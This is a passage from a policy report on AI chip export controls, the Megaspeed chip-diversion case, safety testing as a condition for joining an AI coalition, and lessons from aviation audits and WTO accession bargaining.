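Location checks would confirm that a chip is in the right region, but not always in the right country, because a 400-kilometre circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. An owner could defeat the checks by extracting the chip's secret key or keeping the chip offline, so officials would have to visit when a chip has not responded for a long time. The checks also do not address remote rental, because rented chips stay where they should be.

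The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require controlled AI chips to have location verification before export and require exporters to report diversion they learn of. Its supporters were still pressing Congress to pass it in 2026. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, but Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule does not include a location requirement. A coalition that wanted location verification would have to require it in its own terms or persuade chipmakers to build it in.

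### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing power. It was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with state ties, and became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips reached China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

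The best available figures for Megaspeed's imports come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports at least $4.6 billion for 136,000 chips between the company's launch in 2023 and November 2025. C4ADS gives the same dollar total for 2022 to 2025. The number of chips comes from a second-hand report, but it implies a plausible price for this hardware, about $34,000 per chip. If each chip were only as powerful as an H100, their combined power would be about 179 times the threshold in the November rule.

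More than half of the imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia employees who visited Megaspeed's data centres saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. Smuggling could explain the difference, but many chips may instead have been in storage until Megaspeed had somewhere to install them. It was still building a large data centre in Malaysia in October 2026.

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company in Singapore. But Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwell chips arrived that autumn. If so, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not stop deliveries, possibly because server makers and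 distributors still had stock.

In 2026 Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with the chips missing, which Ang says suggests the chips had never been installed there. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it was checking whether chips brought into the country had left again. Ang also mentions an allegation that Megaspeed's subsidiaries passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. That figure exceeds the customs total and may cover a longer period or other countries.

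Part of Megaspeed's business was renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which US law did not prohibit before November 2026. Megaspeed's ownership still mattered, because exporters already needed a licence for buyers whose ultimate parent was in China. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have Chinese ties. The table shows whether each term would address the three suspected problems.

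| Term | Chinese firms rent the chips | Chips leave the declared site | Chinese owners hide behind a local company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching export controls | No, unless they cover rental | At the border, if customs finds them | No |
| Data centre security standards | No | Only if outsiders steal them | No |
| Customer and ownership checks | Yes | No | Yes, if sellers trace the owners |
| End-user assurance | Only if it bans rental | Makes a lie punishable | Makes a lie punishable |
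| Re-export consent | If it covers changes of use | Makes the move illegal but does not detect it | No |
| Chip registry | No | Yes, with inspections | No |
| Location verification | No | Yes, if the chips answer | No |
| Inspection | If it includes customer records | Yes | If it includes ownership records |

A serious ownership check before the first large sale would probably have helped most, because Megaspeed would have had to explain who was behind it. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia gives BIS a chance to ask about ownership. A registry with random inspections would have been the most direct way to check for missing chips. The June 2025 visit took place after billions of dollars of hardware had arrived. Without a list of serial numbers and locations, inspectors would have had trouble telling a stolen chip from one in a warehouse.

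### Cost, sovereignty and weak enforcement

South-East Asia has a lot of business to lose. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. The share exceeds 45% in Malaysia and Thailand, and the figure for all four countries would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Banks have arranged $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023, and local banks are the largest known lenders. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

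Supporters can reply that most of this cost comes from ending the trade the rule is meant to stop. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026, about two-thirds of it in South-East Asia, so the rule addresses a large loophole. The remote-access control also helps distinguish operators with Chinese customers from those without, since an operator with none loses little except time spent on paperwork.

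This reply does not work for the country-based licence. A Singaporean operator with excellent controls and no Chinese customers needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor in Singapore does not, even if its controls are poor, because the requirement depends on where the parent company is. A coalition could instead approve individual data centres, as BIS began to do in 2024, and offer approval to operators from every member state on the same terms. Singapore's government says it is discussing "trusted access for Singapore companies" with US authorities.

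Governments also object to a foreign state regulating business inside their borders. The US rule can apply when one Malaysian company transfers a chip to another, or when a Malaysian data centre accepts a Chinese customer. Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025 that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion". BIS issued it without prior consultation. The rule is already in force, but other governments can comment until 19 January 2027. Months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had found foreign governments wary of the House bill.

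The governments affected by American chip rules have been cooperative in public. Malaysia told its data centres to comply, and a Thai vice-minister said that Thailand did not want to be a hub for shipping the chips to China. But these governments have limited options while Chinese chips perform much worse, which weakens the usual defence that nobody has to buy American ones. Cooperation under threat may not last once the alternatives improve. Members of a coalition could instead agree the rules together and have each government enforce them under its own law. Officials from the supplier and the host could conduct joint inspections, as BIS agents and Singaporean police did in June 2025.

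Even a willing government may lack people who can recognise a restricted chip, trace a shell company or inspect a large data centre. A coalition can reduce that government's workload by requiring chip sellers and data centres to carry out routine checks, and by paying for shared inspectors. Random checks against a registry need fewer staff than searches of every shipment. These measures don't help if local officials have decided to ignore violations, so the US rule adds penalties for governments.

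Weak enforcement is also a problem on the supplier's side. According to Garekar, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given little help with its own investigation despite repeated requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that the US inquiry stalled after Nvidia intervened. In a joint statement meant to correct "inaccurate information", the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit. Democrats in Congress have asked for the records. Whichever account is correct, a coalition's terms should oblige the supplier to share evidence and answer requests within a fixed time, because a host government cannot investigate an American seller alone.

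US policy on direct sales makes the terms harder to defend. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found mixed signals in the reopening of H200 sales while Congress considered limits on cloud access. A Malaysian operator may reasonably ask why it needs a licence to rent Alibaba a chip that Nvidia may be allowed to sell to Alibaba directly. Washington can answer that it also reviews those sales individually and still withholds newer chips such as Blackwell. But the November threshold counts computing power regardless of chip generation, so renting out 800 H200s requires a licence, as does renting out 400 B200s.

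## Safety testing as a condition of entry

Besides using chip terms to control who gets computing power, a coalition could use a testing term to control what developers do with it. Before joining, a state would have to show that a competent body examines the most powerful models in its territory for dangers such as helping users make cyber or biological weapons. No AI coalition is known to set this condition yet, but researchers have designed several versions of it, and governments have long used a similar one in aviation.

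### What a state can promise

A company can promise to test its own models and let outsiders check the results. By September 2026, several leading AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers. More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on how to make such work credible. But a company can drop its promise, which in any case doesn't bind its competitors. A state can require testing by law for every developer in its territory and punish those that don't comply. It can promise that someone will test their models and act on the results, though not that the models are safe.

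The basic promise a joining state makes is to require developers by law to notify a regulator before a large training run, test the model and hand over the results. A coalition should ask for legislation, because governments can easily reverse weaker instruments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds partly on a 2023 US executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

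The duty also requires a testing body with enough skilled staff and computing power to check what developers report. Other members may want to see its results or send their own evaluators. Foreign access will probably be the hardest promise to obtain, because an evaluator who sees a model's weights or training code could take secrets home. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that states with weaker AI industries may use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some are thought to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A coalition could reduce this risk by letting the national body run the tests and share its findings in confidence, or by having foreign evaluators work only on the developer's premises.

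A state could also promise to tell other members when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it, and to give its regulator the power to stop a release. Without that power, a regulator that finds a dangerous capability can only ask the developer to wait. Even with it, the regulator can't recall a model whose weights a developer in another country has already published.

### Certifying countries

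Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Governments would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each would write them into law and have its own regulator enforce them. The organisation would then audit each country's law and its regulator's ability to enforce it. Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

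In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, national law would require three kinds of licence: one for any model a developer trains with more than about 10^24 operations (individual calculations over the whole training run), one for companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

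After a transition period, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade bans. The bans would then apply to a violator by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law. Under most treaties, punishing a violator takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that founders would find this stronger version harder to agree on, and that it could collapse if one large market left.

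### Testing in return for chips

Belfield proposes dividing the work between two institutions, modelled on the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether states follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The agency would focus more on individual companies and data centres than Trager's organisation would, and might eventually inspect them itself, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

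The agreement needs only the few states that dominate the chip supply chain. Refusing to sell chips to a state would hurt it because new chips soon outperform old ones, so it could not rely on a stockpile for long. The state could start buying again once it complied.

Belfield would introduce the testing condition last. Members would begin with serial numbers and a chip registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later require security features in the chips themselves. Meanwhile, the agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes. This order lets exporters build the means of enforcement before they need them, but for years a state with no testing regime could still import chips.

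Belfield expects resentment from large chip buyers that lack effective rules for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn similar complaints for dividing states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. China might see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips blocked by export controls. That offer is worth less now that Washington licenses some H200 sales to China.

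### Limits on training as a duty of membership

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would begin to require a licence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded this limit.

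Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it into a monitored facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. The coalition would deny AI chips to non-members and could impose sanctions or take stronger action against a state that tried to build superintelligence.

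Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Computing power is an imperfect substitute because, according to research they cite, the amount needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The head of the technical body could therefore change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

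### What the designs ask of states without frontier developers

| Design | What the state would have to do | What it would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified countries | Pass licensing laws, police its large data centres and, in the stronger version, ban AI products from uncertified countries | Markets for its AI products, and possibly chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Adopt rules that meet the agency's standards and track its advanced chips | Large purchases of advanced chips |
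| Draft superintelligence agreement | Declare even small clusters, admit inspectors, and ban large training runs and some research | All AI chips, with sanctions possible |

Trager and colleagues would make certification easier for small states by having the international organisation monitor companies on their behalf. The state would still have to punish violations, but it wouldn't need a technical agency of its own. The trade ban could be a greater burden. If China were uncertified, a small state would have to refuse products that rely on Chinese AI, so the ban would work much like an exclusivity condition. Belfield's agreement would restrict only chip exports, and most importers have few advanced chips to export.

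The draft superintelligence agreement would affect many more organisations because its registration threshold is sixteen H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university or a medium-sized company could afford. Their combined power is about one forty-seventh of the threshold in the US chip rule of November 2026. A state with almost no AI industry might still have dozens of sites to register, and it would have no vote on the executive council unless the United States and China agreed to add it.

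### How aviation authorities rate countries

The nearest working precedent, which Trager and colleagues draw on, comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each member state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. The auditors examine laws and operating rules, and how officials issue licences and resolve safety problems. ICAO publishes the results but leaves punishment to its members.

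The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses whether other governments' oversight of their airlines meets ICAO standards, and places each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply to add US flights, while airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but cannot start new ones. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines kept flying their existing routes, but US airlines could no longer sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The restriction covered every Mexican airline, however safe, because the FAA had found fault with the government's oversight. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023.

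An AI coalition could adopt several features of this system. Auditing regulators takes far fewer people than auditing every product. The auditor needs no power to punish, since each large market can decide for itself whom to keep out. Freezing a country's access at its current level hurts less than a complete ban, so governments may be more willing to do it. With chips, a state that failed its audit would keep its existing data centres but could not expand them.

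The threat of losing access to the US market is weaker in AI than in aviation. A foreign airline has to land in the United States, where officials can stop it, while users can reach a foreign model over the internet or download it. Most states want to buy American AI more than they want to sell their own to Americans, so closing the US market would sway few of them. A coalition would have more leverage if it withheld chips, as Belfield proposes. Trager and colleagues add that the major powers broadly agree on aviation safety but have diverging interests in AI. Aviation authorities can also base their standards on decades of crash investigations, whereas AI regulators have much less evidence on which tests predict harm.

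### The testing institutes and their joint exercises

The international network of government testing institutes is the closest thing to a coalition for AI testing, but it does not require members to pass a law, test a particular model or block a release. The ten founding members agreed in November 2024 to work together on research, testing practice, the interpretation of results, and inclusion and information sharing, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

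The launch announcement gave no admission procedure and left governance questions for later. Membership seems to have depended more on agreement among governments than on any test of competence. Two months before the launch, Belfield listed Germany and Italy, but not Kenya, among the governments forming the network. Kenya became a founding member, while Germany and Italy had no separate seats. AISI's July 2026 list shows no additions.

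In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint exercise of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (questions about a text, some of which the text does not answer) and MMMLU (academic questions in several languages). The teams met weekly, ran two different testing platforms and recorded their settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers.

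The teams found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making the model run more efficiently. For example, a team that sets a shorter limit on answer length may mark the model wrong on a problem that it was about to solve. The conditions for agreement were easy because the institutes were friendly, the benchmarks were established and anyone could download the model's weights. The institutes did not have to negotiate access to an unreleased model or decide whether it was too dangerous to release.

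Later exercises dealt more directly with safety. NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published under the network's current name, covers how well models follow safety rules in different languages. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and reports tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led both exercises. The published lists of participants include Kenya but not the United States, a network member where many leading developers are based. A coalition cannot assume that its most important member will take part in joint testing.

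The network has since focused more on measurement. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026) published best practices for third-party evaluators, whom it considers crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. A coalition that wanted to make testing a condition of entry could use such guidance to judge whether a candidate's institute is competent.

### Testing and current coalition policy

Pax Silica has so far not emphasised safety testing. According to MLex's summary, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Such a general commitment probably leaves room for some testing. A government could require tests only from the few companies able to train frontier models and still call its policy pro-growth. If it proposed licences for developers or a power to block releases, opponents could cite the Statement as a promise to do the opposite.

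The United States would also struggle to ask newcomers to make testing a legal duty when it hasn't done so for its own developers. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the government did not disclose the text, the measures or the starting date. Without these details, another state could not copy the framework.

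Support for compulsory testing is growing elsewhere. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU has also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which does not require testing, so it could support both. The leaders' shared aim could become a condition of entry, but they have not yet founded anything for other states to join. News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, found that lawmakers in places that want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators do and where their work can go wrong.

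### Can tests support a pass or a fail?

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If evaluators try 3,000 times to get harmful help from a model and fail every time, they can be about 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than once in 1,000. If users made a million similar attempts, up to 1,000 could still succeed. This estimate holds only if the evaluators' attempts resemble those of real users, who may be more inventive.

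The problem is worse for agents, because their behaviour depends on the tools and permissions they have. In its paper on the agent exercise, NAAIMES calls agent testing a nascent science. More access for evaluators would help, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes in its title that access to a company does not guarantee useful results.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to control what they publish and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ. A single pass mark would conceal such differences. If the mark were 80 and two competent institutes scored the same model at 78 and 82, a state's admission could depend on which institute it chose.

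Current methods support a pass-or-fail judgment of a state's conduct better than one of a model's safety. Auditors can establish whether the law exists, whether the testing body has qualified staff, whether developers submitted their models, and whether the government reported incidents on time. They should also look for cases in which a bad result delayed or changed a release, because a regulator can complete every form without influencing any developer. The coalition could let a bad test result block a model's release without ever treating a clean result as proof of safety.

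### Could a low standard certify unsafe systems?

If every member accepts every other member's tests, developers have a reason to seek approval from the most lenient institute. Some systems of mutual recognition even forbid repeat testing. Trager and colleagues give the example of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. A ban on repeat testing saves companies money and stops governments from using tests to harass foreign competitors, but it would be dangerous for frontier AI while institutes still disagree about methods. ICAO's aviation standards are a safer model because they set a minimum, and many countries add requirements of their own.

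A weak standard may still be better than none if it gives regulators staff, access and experience, and members can raise it later. But governments and customers may treat the certificate as proof that a model is safe. Members should therefore publish what each test covered, which the United States has not done with its voluntary framework.

Certification would also leave out military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points to exemptions for defence and national security in the EU's AI Act and in many of the other laws the paper covers. Trager and colleagues focus on civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take longer. A certified state could therefore be building dangerous military models that no outside evaluator had seen.

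### Is the duty empty for most states?

Most states have no frontier developer, so a duty to test frontier models would require almost nothing of them today. By the logic of costly signaling, accepting it would therefore give other members little information about them. Many would have trouble carrying out the duty if a developer did arrive. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment would miss confidential arrangements, but other members could not rely on arrangements they did not know about.

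A coalition could give these states duties that suit their resources. A country that hosts large data centres could report big training runs by foreign customers. A country that only uses AI could report incidents and test how well safeguards work in its own languages, as Kenya has helped to do through the network. The network's example suggests that a state can contribute to testing without a model of its own.

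The duty could also matter before a state has any developers. Belfield warns of "compute havens", which would attract developers by offering chips without safety rules, much as tax havens attract companies. A government with no such plans would lose nothing by passing a testing law, but the requirement could screen out one that hopes to become a haven. It would work best on countries that are buying many chips and have no rules yet, but Belfield expects those same countries to object.

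## Fixed criteria or bargained terms, as in WTO accession

A coalition can publish one standard and admit every state that meets it, or it can negotiate separate terms with each applicant. With a published standard, a government can work out what membership would require before it applies, but the founders may have to admit a state they distrust. Bargaining lets the founders demand more and refuse applicants more freely, but an applicant learns the full terms only at the end of the negotiations.

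Few coalitions rely purely on fixed criteria or purely on bargaining. The EU publishes criteria but lets its members judge whether a candidate meets them, and Pax Silica has published none. The WTO, with 166 members, has the best-studied system of bargained entry.

### From application to membership

Article XII of the agreement that founded the WTO lets a government join "on terms to be agreed" with the organisation. The article sets no maximum tariff, list of required laws or deadline. The working procedure comes from a document the WTO's secretariat drew up soon after the organisation opened in 1995. *The accession process* (Hussain, 2012) traces that document to earlier practice under the GATT.

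After a government applies, the members set up a working party, which any of them may join. Working parties have ranged from a handful of members to about 50 in Russia's case (Davis and Wilf, *Joining the Club*, 2017). The applicant describes its trade system in a memorandum, and members send written questions about it. In 2025 alone, Uzbekistan answered more than 200 questions and submitted 30 documents, according to its government's *Progress of Uzbekistan's accession to the World Trade Organization reviewed* (2026). Applicants generally put WTO rules into practice before the working party finishes, according to *WTO Accessions*, a guide from the US Trade Representative. They therefore do much of what membership requires before they have any of its rights.

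Meanwhile, any member that wants better access to the applicant's market can open bilateral talks. The two sides agree on a maximum tariff for each product and on which service industries the applicant will open to foreign firms. The secretariat then merges the bilateral deals into a single set of commitments to all members. If the applicant promises one member a tariff of no more than 15% on tractors and another no more than 10%, all members get the 10% limit. According to the WTO (2026), Ethiopia had signed agreements in 11 of 17 negotiations by November 2026.

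The working party also writes a report that lists the applicant's promises about its laws and policies, and drafts a protocol of accession, the treaty by which the applicant joins. Formally, two-thirds of the members must approve the terms, but in practice they decide by consensus, so each member has a veto. The applicant then accepts the protocol, usually after a vote in its parliament, and becomes a member 30 days later.

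A country with political support for joining the WTO still has to negotiate the details. In March 2026 the EU decided to join any consensus in favour of Uzbekistan's accession, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). By October, Uzbekistan had finished talks with more than 34 states and brought over 70 legal acts into line with WTO rules, as UZA's *JST O'zbekistonda bozor iqtisodiyotiga o'tish bilan bog'liq islohotlarni e'tirof etmoqda* (2026) reports. But in November it still had to settle its farm subsidies, some legislation and the last few bilateral agreements, according to the WTO (2026). It had applied in December 1994, though the talks stopped for 15 of the years since.

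### Terms that only newcomers accept

Because Article XII does not limit the terms of accession, members can ask an applicant to do more than they do themselves. Trade lawyers call these extra promises "WTO-plus" obligations. They were rare until China joined in December 2001, on terms set out in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001).

Two of China's terms made it easier for other members to restrict its exports. One, the non-market-economy clause, dealt with dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, usually the price at home. A Chinese factory that charged $80 for a product both at home and abroad would not be dumping by the usual test. But under the clause, if the factory could not clearly show that market conditions prevailed in its industry, the importing country could ignore Chinese prices and use another country's instead. If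 the product cost $120 there, the importer could find dumping of $40 and add a duty of up to 50%.

This part of the clause expired after 15 years, in December 2016, but the protocol left the rest of the paragraph in force. China and its trading partners then disagreed about whether importing countries could still ignore Chinese prices.

The special safeguard let a member restrict a Chinese product whose imports were rising fast enough to disrupt its market. The two governments first had to consult for 60 days. China could retaliate if the restriction lasted more than two or three years, depending on how imports had grown. *US–Tyres*, a study of a dispute over American tariffs on Chinese tyres, notes that the market disruption test was easier for members to meet than the test for the WTO's general safeguard. The general safeguard also ostensibly affects all exporters of a product, whereas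 the special one applied only to China. The special safeguard ended in December 2013, after 12 years.

China also agreed to enforce only those trade rules that it had published, and to let companies appeal against officials' decisions. It accepted yearly reviews for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year. It also promised, with no end date, to abolish export taxes except on listed goods, while most other members remain free to tax exports. In 2014 the WTO's judges ruled that Chinese export duties on rare earths broke this promise, and China removed them the following year.

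China's talks took 15 years, starting with its application to the GATT in 1986. Members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989 and demanded more when they resumed in 1992. Davis and Wilf estimate that if China had joined in 1989, its trade might have been more than twice its actual level by 2001.

Russia applied in 1993 and joined in August 2012, 19 years later. Some of the obstacles had little to do with trade. Davis and Wilf cite research on how the United States held up the talks over a series of security conflicts. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, withheld its consent until the two governments agreed in November 2011 on outside monitoring of trade across their disputed borders.

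### How long applicants wait

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts 38 WTO accessions since 1995, which took about 10.5 years on average. The least developed countries took almost 13. The two latest entrants, Comoros and Timor-Leste, joined in August 2024 and were the first in eight years. Another 22 governments are still negotiating, an average of 19.5 years into the process.

A new applicant should probably expect to wait longer than 10.5 years, because that average leaves out states still waiting. But the 19.5-year figure includes long periods in which some applicants hardly tried to join. At a ministerial conference in 2026, the WTO's Director-General called the process "arduous" and singled out Ethiopia and Uzbekistan as making significant progress towards joining that year, according to ENA's *WTO Commends Ethiopia's Progress Toward Membership*. Both were still negotiating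 in November.

Bargaining can also be quick. South Korea applied to the GATT in 1966 and joined in 1967, after three meetings of its working party. Many former colonies joined without negotiation, because the GATT had a separate rule for territories whose rulers were already members. The WTO dropped that rule. It also covers more subjects than the GATT did, such as services and patents, so its members have more to ask of applicants.

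### Who gets easier terms

Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, compared what 18 recent entrants had to concede on individual products, controlling for their previous tariffs and other differences between the countries. Entrants whose markets were more valuable to existing members had to open them more. In ordinary trade rounds, a large market is a bargaining advantage because a government can offer access to it in return for access elsewhere. An applicant can't do this because members don't have to offer new concessions in exchange. Their exporters can press for lower tariffs in the markets they care about most.

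Pelc found that middle-income countries got the strictest terms. Members demanded less of the poorest countries, and the richest had the most skilled negotiators. But UNCTAD's figures show that the poorest countries still have not joined quickly.

A hard accession may bring larger rewards. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, compared states that joined within days and changed nothing with states that negotiated for over a decade and had to open their markets. States with more rigorous accessions gained more trade from membership. The finding supports strict terms when the terms themselves produce the benefit, as tariff cuts do by making imports cheaper. It offers little evidence about terms that only transfer something to existing members, because a state doesn't gain more from membership by handing over more minerals or investment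 on entry.

Davis and Wilf argue that politics matters more than trade policy in deciding which states join the GATT and the WTO, and when. Using data from 1948 to 2014, they analyzed the timing of applications across 144 states and the length of negotiations for 80. They measured political alignment by how democratic a state was, how many members were its allies, and how often it voted with the United States at the United Nations.

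Davis and Wilf found that states that voted more often with the United States applied sooner. States at the 75th percentile for voting with the United States were 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in their first year of eligibility than states at the 25th percentile, and the gap later reached 32 points. Democracies and states that voted with the United States also finished their negotiations faster, though alliances made no clear difference at that stage. Neither openness to trade nor dependence on trade with members consistently predicted early application or fast negotiations.

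Members used their discretion to help some applicants and hold back others. Before South Korea applied, the head of the GATT told its government that members expected only a few tariff cuts as a gesture, and during the talks the United States withdrew its demands on cars. Poland, which the United States hoped to draw away from the Soviet Union, kept its planned economy and promised to import more from members each year. To help Japan join in 1955, the United States offered tariff cuts to other members that lowered their tariffs for Japan. Iran applied in 1996, but for nine years the United States refused to let a working party form, saying each year that it was still reviewing Iran's trade policies.

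Davis and Wilf do not claim to have proved causation, since aligned states may differ in other ways that make joining easier. They also warn against comparing the GATT and the WTO directly, because the few states that applied to the WTO had stayed out of the GATT for decades. Davis's 2023 book, *Discriminatory Clubs*, extends the argument beyond trade, arguing that governments use membership of international organisations to favour friends and exclude rivals, and that vague entry rules help them do so.

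### Weighing the two designs

Fixed criteria hold every applicant to the same rules, but a rule that one state can easily meet can be ruinous for another. Bargaining could correct this by asking less of states that would struggle to comply. Pelc's results suggest that it does so for the poorest states, but that middle-income states are asked for more because they have attractive markets and less experienced negotiators.

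The main advantage of a published standard is predictability. A government can pass the necessary laws before it applies, show its parliament what the country will get in return, and complain publicly if it meets the standard and the members still refuse it. WTO applicants, by contrast, don't know how many members will open bilateral talks or what each will ask for. The advantage depends on who decides whether an applicant has met the standard. If the members themselves decide, they can reject a state for political reasons and cite flaws in its application, much as the United States did with Iran. An independent assessor with a deadline would make such rejections harder.

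Neither fixed criteria nor bargained terms are always faster. Founders may need years to agree on a standard, while one government can strike a bilateral deal in weeks. Bargaining becomes slow when dozens of members can each add demands and few of them strongly want the applicant to join.

Accession terms also tend to get stricter over time. As more states have joined the WTO, applicants have had to make more commitments on rules and accept lower tariff ceilings, and the process has taken longer. Members seem to have learned how much they can ask. Each new member can also join the next applicant's working party and make its own demands. An applicant's bargaining power falls as more of its trading partners join, because it loses more by staying out.

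A published standard prevents this only if members cannot raise it for newcomers alone. If existing members later want stricter rules, they should have to meet those rules too, perhaps with time to adjust.

Rivalry between coalitions could make accession terms more lenient. Davis and Wilf found that members offered lenient terms during the Cold War and began to impose more economic conditions only after it ended. An AI coalition that competes with a rival for members may likewise be unable to demand much from applicants, even if its rules allow it to.

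### Three applicants to an AI coalition

Suppose three states apply to join an AI coalition. One makes chipmaking machines, one mines minerals used in chips, and one hosts large data centres. The coalition's published standard requires every member to control exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, keep a chip registry open to inspection, and make data centres screen their customers. Side deals are extra terms the coalition negotiates on top of the standard. The numbers below are invented.

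| Applicant | Value of membership | Cost of the standard | Gain without a side deal | Side deal | Gain with the side deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | 50 | 60 | −10, so it stays out | Receives guaranteed orders worth 20 | 10 |
| Mineral supplier | 30 | 5 | 25 | Signs a supply contract that costs it 15 | 10 |
| Data-centre host | 100 | 40 | 60 | Invests 50 in joint projects | 10 |

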